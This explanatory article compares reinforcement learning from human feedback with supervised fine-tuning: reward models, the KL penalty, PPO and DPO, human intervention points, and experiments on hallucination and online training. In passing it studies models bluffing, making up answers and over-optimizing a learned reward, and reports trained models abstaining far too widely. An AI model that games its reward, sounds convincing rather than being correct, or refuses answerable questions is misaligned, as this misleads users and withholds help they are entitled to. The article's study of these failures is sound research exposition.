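# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how people steer AI models with it, and whether it outperforms supervised fine-tuning

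## How the method works and where people can intervene

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs for the same request and pick the one they think is best. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that score well. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people, or sometimes a stronger model, supply good answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them.

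Researchers turned to human judgement for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique to such problems, first in control tasks and later in summarising text. Early systems controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Most later work copies the version used for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). ChatGPT then made RLHF widely known. Today it is one of several training stages, alongside training on automatic checks of correctness (verifiable rewards) and on judgements by other models (AI feedback).

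In the standard recipe, RLHF starts from the model that SFT produced. The claim that RLHF outperforms SFT therefore usually means that SFT followed by RLHF outperforms SFT alone.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until those probabilities fit a huge body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), reports that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

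A pretrained model continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for online gambling rules and the rights of plant breeders. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in the web edition of the RLHF Book textbook, gives another example: a pretrained model asked "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

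SFT fixes this with further training on pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y. Training drives down a quantity, the loss:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here π is the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example. A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model already gives it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. The only change to the calculation in fine-tuning is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions.

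This formula doesn't measure how good the alternatives are. If the example has "begin" and the model moves probability from "begin" to "start", the loss rises by as much as if the same probability had gone to nonsense.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF begins by sampling several answers to the same prompt. In the InstructGPT project, models, mostly SFT models, produced four to nine answers per prompt, and contractors from a team of about 40 ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, and the rankings covered 33,000.

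Turning choices into scores takes a statistical model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer's chance rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. The formula therefore allows for people disagreeing or making mistakes, especially when two answers have similar rewards.

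The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log P(preferred beats rejected) over all the pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such data determines only differences in reward, since adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted choice the same. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

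Reward models often fail to predict labelers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out. Some of the error arises because the labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

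### Reward minus a penalty

The next stage needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this stage. Human judgement now affects the policy only through the reward model, which can score as many new answers as the developers want to generate.

The quantity to maximize has two parts:

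average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the reference model, usually the SFT model, frozen as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers that the policy itself gives. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves away. The penalty weight β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having a penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a brake the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Raising the learned score past the point where real quality follows is over-optimization, and the penalty is the usual guard against it.

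This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers.

Zeng and colleagues use a prompt in which a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. In a simplified version with only three possible replies, A says to tell the professor you were busy, B is a bare apology, and C is an apology with a reason and a new date. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their total, 2.79, gives the fourth column below. Halving β squares the multipliers.

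| Reply | Reward | Reference model | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | SFT optimum, C as sole example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.76 at β = 0.5. Reply A becomes less likely, but its probability never reaches zero. Because the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a reply that started with zero probability would stay at zero however high its reward.

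SFT on one demonstrated answer instead pushes the model to give that answer every time. If the person writes C, the loss starts at −log 0.2 = 1.61 and reaches its minimum of zero when C has all the probability. The example doesn't show whether B is better than A. If the person had written B because C did not come to mind, the optimum would be B every time, for a reward of 1. Real SFT uses thousands of examples and stops well short of this extreme, but it pushes in the same direction.

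The very first step of training already shows the contrast. Imagine that the model holds one adjustable raw score per reply and converts the scores to probabilities in the standard way. A first SFT step on C moves the raw scores of A, B and C in the proportions −0.50, −0.30 and +0.80. A first step on expected reward moves them by −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26. SFT pushes B down because B is not the example. Reward training pushes B up, because B's reward of 1 beats the current average of 0.70. (B slips back later, once C's growing share has lifted the average above 1.)

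### PPO and DPO

The best policy has a formula, but developers cannot compute it directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3's, there are about 10⁵¹ possible answers just ten tokens long. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum by trial and error.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert describes policy-gradient methods as multiplying the direction in which to move the parameters to make an output more likely by a number for how good that output was. The update makes the output more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is normally the advantage, which is how much better or worse the output did than expected, so a reply with a decent score still becomes less likely if the policy usually does better on that prompt.

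Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, limits the size of each update. Making several updates from one batch reduces the need for fresh samples, which take a lot of compute to generate. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this without a limit often leads to destructively large changes. PPO takes the ratio of the current probability of an action (a token, in language models) to its probability when the policy took it, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with that band averaged 0.82. With no limit of any kind, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. The band keeps each update close to the previous policy, while the KL penalty keeps the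 whole run close to the SFT model.

PPO is computationally demanding because it uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model, and a value model that estimates, at each token, how well the answer is likely to turn out. Some newer methods don't need the value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

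Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and the sampling as well. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then the difference in reward between two answers must equal

β × log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β × log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]

and the troublesome Z(x) cancels. The example bears this out. For replies C and A at β = 1, log(0.53/0.20) − log(0.18/0.50) comes to 2, which is the difference in their rewards. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward difference and trains the policy itself to make people's recorded choices probable. Each update raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, with more force where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model could degenerate.

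DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF and aims at the same objective, but it can produce a different policy because it learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example in which the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The dataset holds one comparison, which favours the first answer over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two. A policy that mostly gives the third answer, which no one has judged, can therefore minimise the loss. RLHF with an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model would rule out that policy.

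### Three differences in one comparison

"RLHF against SFT" sounds like a contrast between two algorithms. It bundles together three separate changes.

One difference is that SFT learns from demonstrations and RLHF from comparisons. Liu and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or harmlessness that have no single correct form. Zeng and colleagues add that demonstrations usually cost more. However, a demonstration specifies every token of an answer, while a comparison records only one choice.

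SFT also uses a different loss from RLHF and DPO. It raises the probability of its example answers, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1. RLHF and DPO directly lower the probability of bad answers. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, rewrites DPO's update as a policy-gradient step in which the preferred answer earns +1 and the rejected answer −1, which makes DPO's similarity to RLHF clearer. Cai describes supervised learning as instructive feedback, which supplies the right answer, and reinforcement learning as evaluative feedback, which grades an answer the learner has tried.

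The methods also differ in where their training samples come from. SFT and ordinary DPO train on a fixed set of texts (offline data). PPO trains on what the model produces during training (on-policy data), so the feedback addresses the model's current mistakes, including ones no one foresaw when collecting the data.

These three can vary independently, and some existing methods mix them. When no reference model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by applying the SFT loss to the preferred answers in a comparison dataset and ignoring the rest. Rejection sampling draws several answers from the model, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them with the SFT loss. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zeng and colleagues describe, uses only demonstrations and treats each one as the preferred answer in a comparison with the model's own attempt.

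| Method | What people supply | Pushes bad outputs down directly | Where the training samples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | No | Fixed set |
| SFT on preferred answers | Comparisons | No | Fixed set |
| Rejection sampling | Comparisons, through a reward model | No | The model |
| DPO | Comparisons | Yes | Fixed set |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | Yes | Fixed set and the model |
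| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons, through a reward model | Yes | The model |

The InstructGPT comparison moves from the first row to the last in a single step and also adds tens of thousands of prompts. A win for RLHF in such a trial is evidence about the two methods as developers use them, but it doesn't show which of the changes produced it, or whether SFT with a comparable budget would have done as well.

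### Where people can step in

A system is intervenable if people can deliberately correct it, during training or while it acts. The word is uncommon in writing on RLHF. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses it more narrowly, for the design of workplace systems. In that sense, an intervention changes an automated process for a limited time or a single case, after which the system resumes normal operation. For example, a driver intervenes by halting a self-parking car until a group of preschoolers has passed. Herrmann calls permanent changes, such as retraining, "reconfiguration", a term that would cover almost all of RLHF. The broader sense is more useful for a training method because most chances to correct a model come before anyone uses it.

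People can first intervene in the demonstrations, by adding, rewriting or deleting examples. This is the only stage where they can dictate exact wording. For the first InstructGPT models, labelers also wrote the prompts, because users of the older GPT-3 rarely typed instructions.

Rater instructions are easy to overlook, but they broadly affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's labelers worked from detailed written guidance and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on a potentially harmful request, the training guidance put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could properly choose differently between the same two answers under the two sets of rules, and a reward model trained on choices made under the second set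 would have steered the policy toward different behavior. The choice of raters also affects what the model learns. OpenAI selected its contractors with a screening test that covered, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs.

People can use the comparisons to respond to what the model actually does. If it has picked up a bad habit, developers can sample answers that show it, have raters rank them lower, and train again. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle of collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy can repeat indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from the SFT models and only some from policies already trained with RLHF.

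The reward model gives developers a way to intervene that SFT lacks. They can test it on answers they choose before using it to train a policy, and refit or replace it if it ranks those answers badly. Corrections and errors in the reward model both affect every prompt used to train the policy, including prompts no rater saw. DPO loses much of this control because its reward is only implicit in the policy, and the practical way to change it is to change the preference pairs and train again.

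People can also adjust the penalty weight, a number that determines how far the feedback can change the model. In the example above, halving it raised the probability of reply C from 0.53 to 0.80. Lowering the weight strengthens the effects of good and bad feedback alike. OpenAI added a second setting because RLHF had made its models worse on some public language tests. Its researchers mixed in updates on pretraining text, with a weight they chose, and recovered most of the lost performance.

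People also choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep, and they don't always choose the one with the lowest loss. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving, and they selected the final SFT model by its reward-model score. Human preferences therefore shaped the SFT model too, which makes it a somewhat stronger baseline than imitation alone would have produced.

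Last, people can correct a system while it is running. Herrmann counts a short command such as "slow down" as an intervention. A chatbot user who asks for a shorter answer does much the same, changing the reply but not the model's parameters. Live corrections can still feed back into training. In Herrmann's example, drivers keep suspending a truck's brake assistant at motorway entrances because merging cars set it off. If the system records those moments, engineers can see that it needs a permanent change and can use the records as examples for retraining.

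People can also intervene in SFT through the demonstrations, the guidance for the people who write them, the choice of checkpoint and live correction. RLHF adds the comparisons, the reward model and the penalty weight. These let people correct behaviour that they can recognise but could not have written out themselves. They also give people less direct control, because a rater's choice affects the policy only through the reward model, which mispredicted more than a quarter of such choices in OpenAI's tests.

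## Theoretical arguments for and against an advantage over imitation

RLHF and SFT differ in the data that people supply, the loss, and the source of the training samples. Each difference has prompted an argument that RLHF should produce the better model. But an argument from information theory suggests that training through a reward model should gain nothing, because the reward model can hold no more information than the human choices it was trained on.

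### Judging an answer and writing one

A model trained by imitation learns the mistakes in its examples too. Ouyang and colleagues include a demonstration in which a labeler had to find a negative trend in a news passage about unemployment. In the passage, weekly jobless claims rise from 866,000 to 870,000, but the labeler wrote that they rose from 860,000. SFT on this example makes the model more likely to give the wrong figure, whereas a rater checking two answers against the passage could have picked the one with the right figure.

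Training on judgements can therefore make a model better than its demonstrators, provided that their answers leave room for improvement and the learned reward is accurate enough to guide the model towards it. But if the demonstrators are experts with time to check their work and the raters are in a hurry, SFT could work better. Imitation is also less limited than the argument implies, because it can produce a model that is more accurate than the average labeler. If nine in ten labelers copy a figure correctly, a model that has learned those proportions and always gives its most likely answer will copy it correctly every time.

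The SFT loss also penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstrator. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) finds this objection intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works very well in practice.

### What negative feedback adds

Goldberg gives more weight to an argument from learning theory. Demonstrations are all positive examples, so a careless or hostile teacher can mislead a learner by leaving some out. If the rule is "even numbers" and the learner guesses "all whole numbers", every example the teacher shows will fit the wrong guess. A learner who can ask whether 7 fits the rule finds the mistake at once, as long as the teacher answers truthfully.

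SFT is less exposed to this problem than a learner of yes-or-no rules, because the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs must add up to 1. A model trained on thousands of even numbers and no odd ones will therefore give odd numbers a low probability. But the argument still applies to situations that the demonstrations rarely or never cover.

Negative feedback also helps only if it distinguishes between outputs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a version of SPIN, the method that trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own attempt. With a linear loss, the pushes against the model's own outputs cancel on average, which leaves exactly the SFT update. The three replies to the late-assignment prompt show why. The model gives reply B 30% of the time, and each time, the push against B lowers its raw score by 0.7. The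 other 70% of the time, a push against A or C raises B's score by 0.3. The average change is zero for B, and the same holds for A and C.

In RLHF, the model being trained gets feedback from a reward model rather than directly from people. The reward model learned from a fixed set of human judgments and can be wrong about new cases.

### Errors that build on each other

During SFT, a model predicts each token of an example from the human-written tokens before it. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, which may include mistakes that no demonstrator made. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

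If a model errs on one token in a thousand in contexts like its training data, and recovers from each error immediately, a 200-token answer will contain 0.2 wrong tokens on average. If one error makes every later token wrong, the average is about 19. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the answer's length. The standard remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, have an expert label the situations it gets into with the correct action, and train on those labels. The expected number of errors then grows only in proportion to length.

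This argument is weaker for language than for driving. A car that has drifted can steer back, and on-policy training can teach it how. Swamy and colleagues point out that the usual case for interaction rests on learning to recover, which is hard for a language model because it can't delete what it has written. It can still write a correction afterwards if it has been trained to. Language models also seldom go off course completely. They more often get stuck repeating phrases, and researchers disagree about why.

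Even if exposure bias is a serious problem, it is a reason to train on the model's own outputs, not to prefer comparisons to demonstrations. The robotics fix uses an expert's demonstrations throughout, and DPO, which learns from comparisons, has the same mismatch as SFT when it trains on a fixed dataset.

### Spreading probability and concentrating it

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. SFT minimises the forward version, KL(p ‖ π), where p is the distribution of demonstrated answers. RLHF's objective, reward minus a penalty, is equal to

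β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

where π* is the best policy from the formula given earlier. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). Forward KL is an average over the demonstrations and becomes large when the model gives one of them too little probability. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own outputs and becomes large when the model produces something that the target makes very unlikely.

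The difference matters when a model cannot match its target. Suppose that half the demonstrators, asked to name an American city, write "New York" and half write "San Diego", and that the model must choose its second word without regard to its first. It minimizes forward KL by using each word half the time, so half its answers are "San York" or "New Diego". Under reverse KL with the same target, any chance of producing either of these makes the divergence infinite, so the best policy always names the same real city.

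A real language model does take its first word into account when choosing the second. If it can match the target exactly, both divergences are zero at the same policy, so minimizing either one gives the same result. The methods differ more in their targets, because SFT's target includes the mediocre demonstrations in proportion to their number, while RLHF's gives less probability to answers with low rewards.

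SFT uses forward KL, but RLHF uses both forward and reverse KL. Swamy and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to people's choices is a forward-KL step, because it makes the recorded data as likely as possible. Only the step from reward model to policy uses reverse KL. Their experiments also suggest that concentration does not explain the whole advantage. They sampled from all their policies at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model almost always picks its most likely next token. Every policy's outputs were thus highly concentrated, but the policies trained on fresh samples still performed better.

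### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that even correct demonstrations can teach a model to make up answers. The Decoder, a news site, reports the examples from his talk. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". This fact was probably in the model's pretraining data, so the example teaches the model to state what it knows. Now suppose the data also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", was not in its pretraining data. This example teaches the model to produce a plausible title without knowing the real one. If the example answer is instead "I don't know" and the model does know, it learns to withhold information.

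In Goldberg's version of the argument, a model fine-tuned on a fact it hasn't already learned either memorises that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or generalises from it and learns to make up answers. Developers can't simply remove the harmful examples because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, made-up answers are usually wrong and earn low scores, so in the long run the model should come to answer from facts it has learned or to abstain. Goldberg limits the claim to questions the model must answer from memory, which excludes creative writing and tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt.

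One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, so the model learns a new fact just as it would in pretraining. That may be true of "Solo", but it doesn't help with questions outside the training data. Another commenter gave the example of country populations. Training on the populations of some countries teaches a model to answer with a number, but not the right numbers for the other countries.

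The more serious objection came from OpenAI's own results. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, gives figures that combine all model sizes. GPT-3 made up facts in 41.4% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 7.8%, but RLHF then raised it to 17.2%. (The InstructGPT paper gives 21% for RLHF.)

A commenter replied that only the largest model shows this reversal. That would not help the argument much, since developers most want to use the largest model. A better reply is that the figures come from the kind of task Goldberg had left out of the claim. Ouyang and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model added information on a task like summarising, where the prompt contained everything it needed.

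TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, is a closer test because the model has to answer from memory. Across model sizes, OpenAI reports scores of 20.6% for SFT and 41.3% for RLHF. The results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, favor RLHF less clearly. Ouyang and colleagues tested these models with plain questions and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

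| 175B model | True, plain format | True and informative, plain format | True, told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

In the plain format, the SFT model gave false answers 48.5% of the time, compared with 28.8% for InstructGPT, the model in the last row. When told to abstain if unsure, the SFT model gave far fewer false answers than InstructGPT, 14.8% compared with 39.0%, mostly by giving true but uninformative replies. SFT had therefore not removed the model's ability to withhold an answer. TruthfulQA is still an imperfect test of Schulman's argument, because it measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and the correct answers may well have been in a model's pretraining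 data.

Lin, Gao and colleagues later tested the mechanism more directly in *FLAME*. They found that SFT on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make a model more factual. In their account, training on new or unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination, as Schulman argued. But they traced hallucination to the reinforcement learning stage as well as to SFT.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above one half. The method is a version of GRPO, which compares the reward for each response with the average for a group of responses to the same question. Abstaining scores above average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and below average in the reverse case. Training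 therefore encourages the model to answer or abstain depending on its own success rate, and no one has to work out beforehand what it knows.

They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answering from memory. Responses counted as neither right nor wrong are abstentions.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
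| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

After SFT, the model stopped abstaining and made many more mistakes, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect. Some of the damage probably came instead from training on answers without reasoning, because the untrained model reasons step by step before answering. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after SFT, which suggests that the model had stopped working problems through.

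SFT did much better when its training data reflected what the model knew. For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the example answer with "I don't know" if none of them was correct. Wrong answers fell to 33.5%, but the model learned to abstain far too widely. A version that could read retrieved documents abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems after the same kind of training. Schulman had predicted this kind of failure, arguing that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so.

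Reinforcement learning alone did not reduce wrong answers. When abstaining counted as a wrong answer, the model never abstained and was wrong more often than before training. The results also depended on the quality of the checker that graded the answers. When TruthRL used a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on over 96% of questions and got essentially none right.

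These results support a reward for correctness that allows the model to abstain. They are less informative about RLHF, whose reward comes from people's preferences. The RLHF model, whose training Wei and colleagues don't describe, was wrong less often than the SFT model but more often than the model with no further training. Schulman also had doubts about human preferences. According to The Decoder, he said that a reward model trained on rankings gives little indication of how much better one answer is than another, that labelers may lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", RLHF, too, will teach the model to bluff.

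### Why a reward model should not help

Swamy and colleagues question an assumption behind most of the arguments so far, that learning a reward and then training against it is worth the trouble. Developers can train the policy directly on a set of preference comparisons, as DPO does, or they can fit a reward model to the same comparisons and use it to grade fresh samples from the policy. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. The reward model therefore contains at most as much information about people's preferences as the comparisons did. The fresh samples don't add any either, since no person judges them.

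Swamy and colleagues formalize this by proving that RLHF and direct maximum-likelihood training on the comparisons produce the same policy under three assumptions. First, the reward models under consideration are exactly the rewards defined by the available policies, where a policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Second, training finds the true optimum at every stage. Third, a bonus for spreading probability out replaces the pull towards the reference model.

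In the proof, both methods first find the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. They search the same set of rewards, so they find the same one. In the direct method, that reward is the log-probability of the policy, so finding the reward also gives the policy. RLHF must then find the best policy for the reward, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Because the reward is the log-probability of the direct method's policy, its exponential is the probability under that policy, and RLHF ends with the same policy.

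For example, suppose that people comparing the late-assignment replies prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, up to a constant. Without a reference model, the best policy for those rewards gives the replies probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A policy fitted directly to the same choices must have log-probabilities that rise by 1 from A to B and from B to C, which gives the same probabilities. A second theorem includes the reference model and shows that RLHF then matches DPO, as long as the policies under consideration include the optimum.

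### The experiment that contradicted the theorem

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match these assumptions as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 preference comparisons. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons, and both arms used DPO. In the offline arm, the policy trained on the human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst.

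The theorem implies that the two arms should perform equally well, but GPT-4o, judging summaries of 600 test posts, clearly preferred the online arm's. Both arms took the same number of steps, so extra training didn't explain the difference. The online policies also scored better on the mathematical objective that both arms were meant to optimise, which rules out a peculiarity of the judge. An online round even improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same comparisons. The comparisons evidently contained useful information that the policy had not learned from them through direct training.

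### Six possible explanations

One argument for an advantage is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, since feedback on answers the policy is likely to give sounds more useful than feedback on old ones. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how fresh samples would help when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. In principle, a computer could work out the best policy from that reward model without drawing any samples. This objection is theoretical, so sampling may still help in practice.

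One possible explanation for why offline training does worse than online training is that it fails to keep the model close to the reference model. DPO can shift probability to answers that no one has judged, which an explicit penalty would discourage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, earlier studies that added the penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap, and methods with no reference model at all have performed well. In Swamy and colleagues' own trial, both arms used the same form of regularisation.

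Online training's advantage probably doesn't come from an easier optimisation problem, since online and offline training use the same optimiser. Fresh samples might still make the solution easier to find, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. If so, more samples should help more. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the SFT dataset, the win rate barely changed.

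Even if reward models make better use of varied data, that can't fully explain why an online round improves an offline DPO policy. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, an online round still improved the policy.

Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implicit in policies, with and without a reference model, and found that the ordinary ones were better at picking the best summary from a batch. They were also better at predicting held-out choices between familiar kinds of answers, which might explain their success on new ones. That would still leave open why they learned more from the same data.

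*Judging is simpler than generating.* Swamy and colleagues favour this explanation, known as the generation-verification gap. Checking a finished path through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model has to judge a finished summary, while a policy has to choose a first word that leads towards a good summary. The policy's token probabilities in effect encode how well each possible continuation is likely to turn out, which can be far more complicated than the reward itself.

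On this account, the theorem's assumptions leave out how neural networks learn. The set of possible reward models may be as large as the set of possible policies, but networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. The fitted reward model is therefore fairly simple, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for simple rewards. Offline training has to search all policies with the same limited data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further idealised conditions, offline training restricted to that smaller set would match RLHF. The only known practical way to impose this restriction is to learn the reward first.

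### Shrinking the gap between judging and generating

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage wherever judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues created this condition in two ways.

The researchers first made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. With this change, the online round improved the win rate over offline DPO by only about one percentage point. The gain may also have been small because two words leave little room for any method to do better.

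They then made judging harder by changing the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. The reward model wasn't given the reference, so to predict the score well it would have had to work out the reference for each post, and a model that could do that could also write the reference itself. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline training did raise the score slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

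Both results are also evidence against the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the online arm trained on fresh samples in these experiments too, and they hardly helped.

Other evidence fits this explanation less closely. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The explanation also implies that the online advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the policy would learn everything from enough comparisons. When Swamy and colleagues trained on various fractions of their dataset, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points. They infer that summarising needs far more comparisons than they had, which leaves the prediction untested. They claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it, and their support comes from one task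 and one family of fairly small models.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on factual questions, with retrieved documents available. DPO on fixed pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO on refreshed pairs lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL, which samples throughout training, reached 18.8%. Unlike the summarising trial, this comparison changes both the algorithm and the source of the samples, so it can't separate their effects.

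### How far this carries over to SFT

Swamy and colleagues mainly compare online with offline preference training. Both methods start from an SFT model and use people's comparisons, so the experiments don't compare RLHF with SFT on demonstrations. They argue that the same reasoning extends to SFT, and they cite studies in which interactive forms of imitation outperform ordinary imitation. Their only theorem specifically about SFT, the SPIN result, shows no benefit from using the model's own samples.

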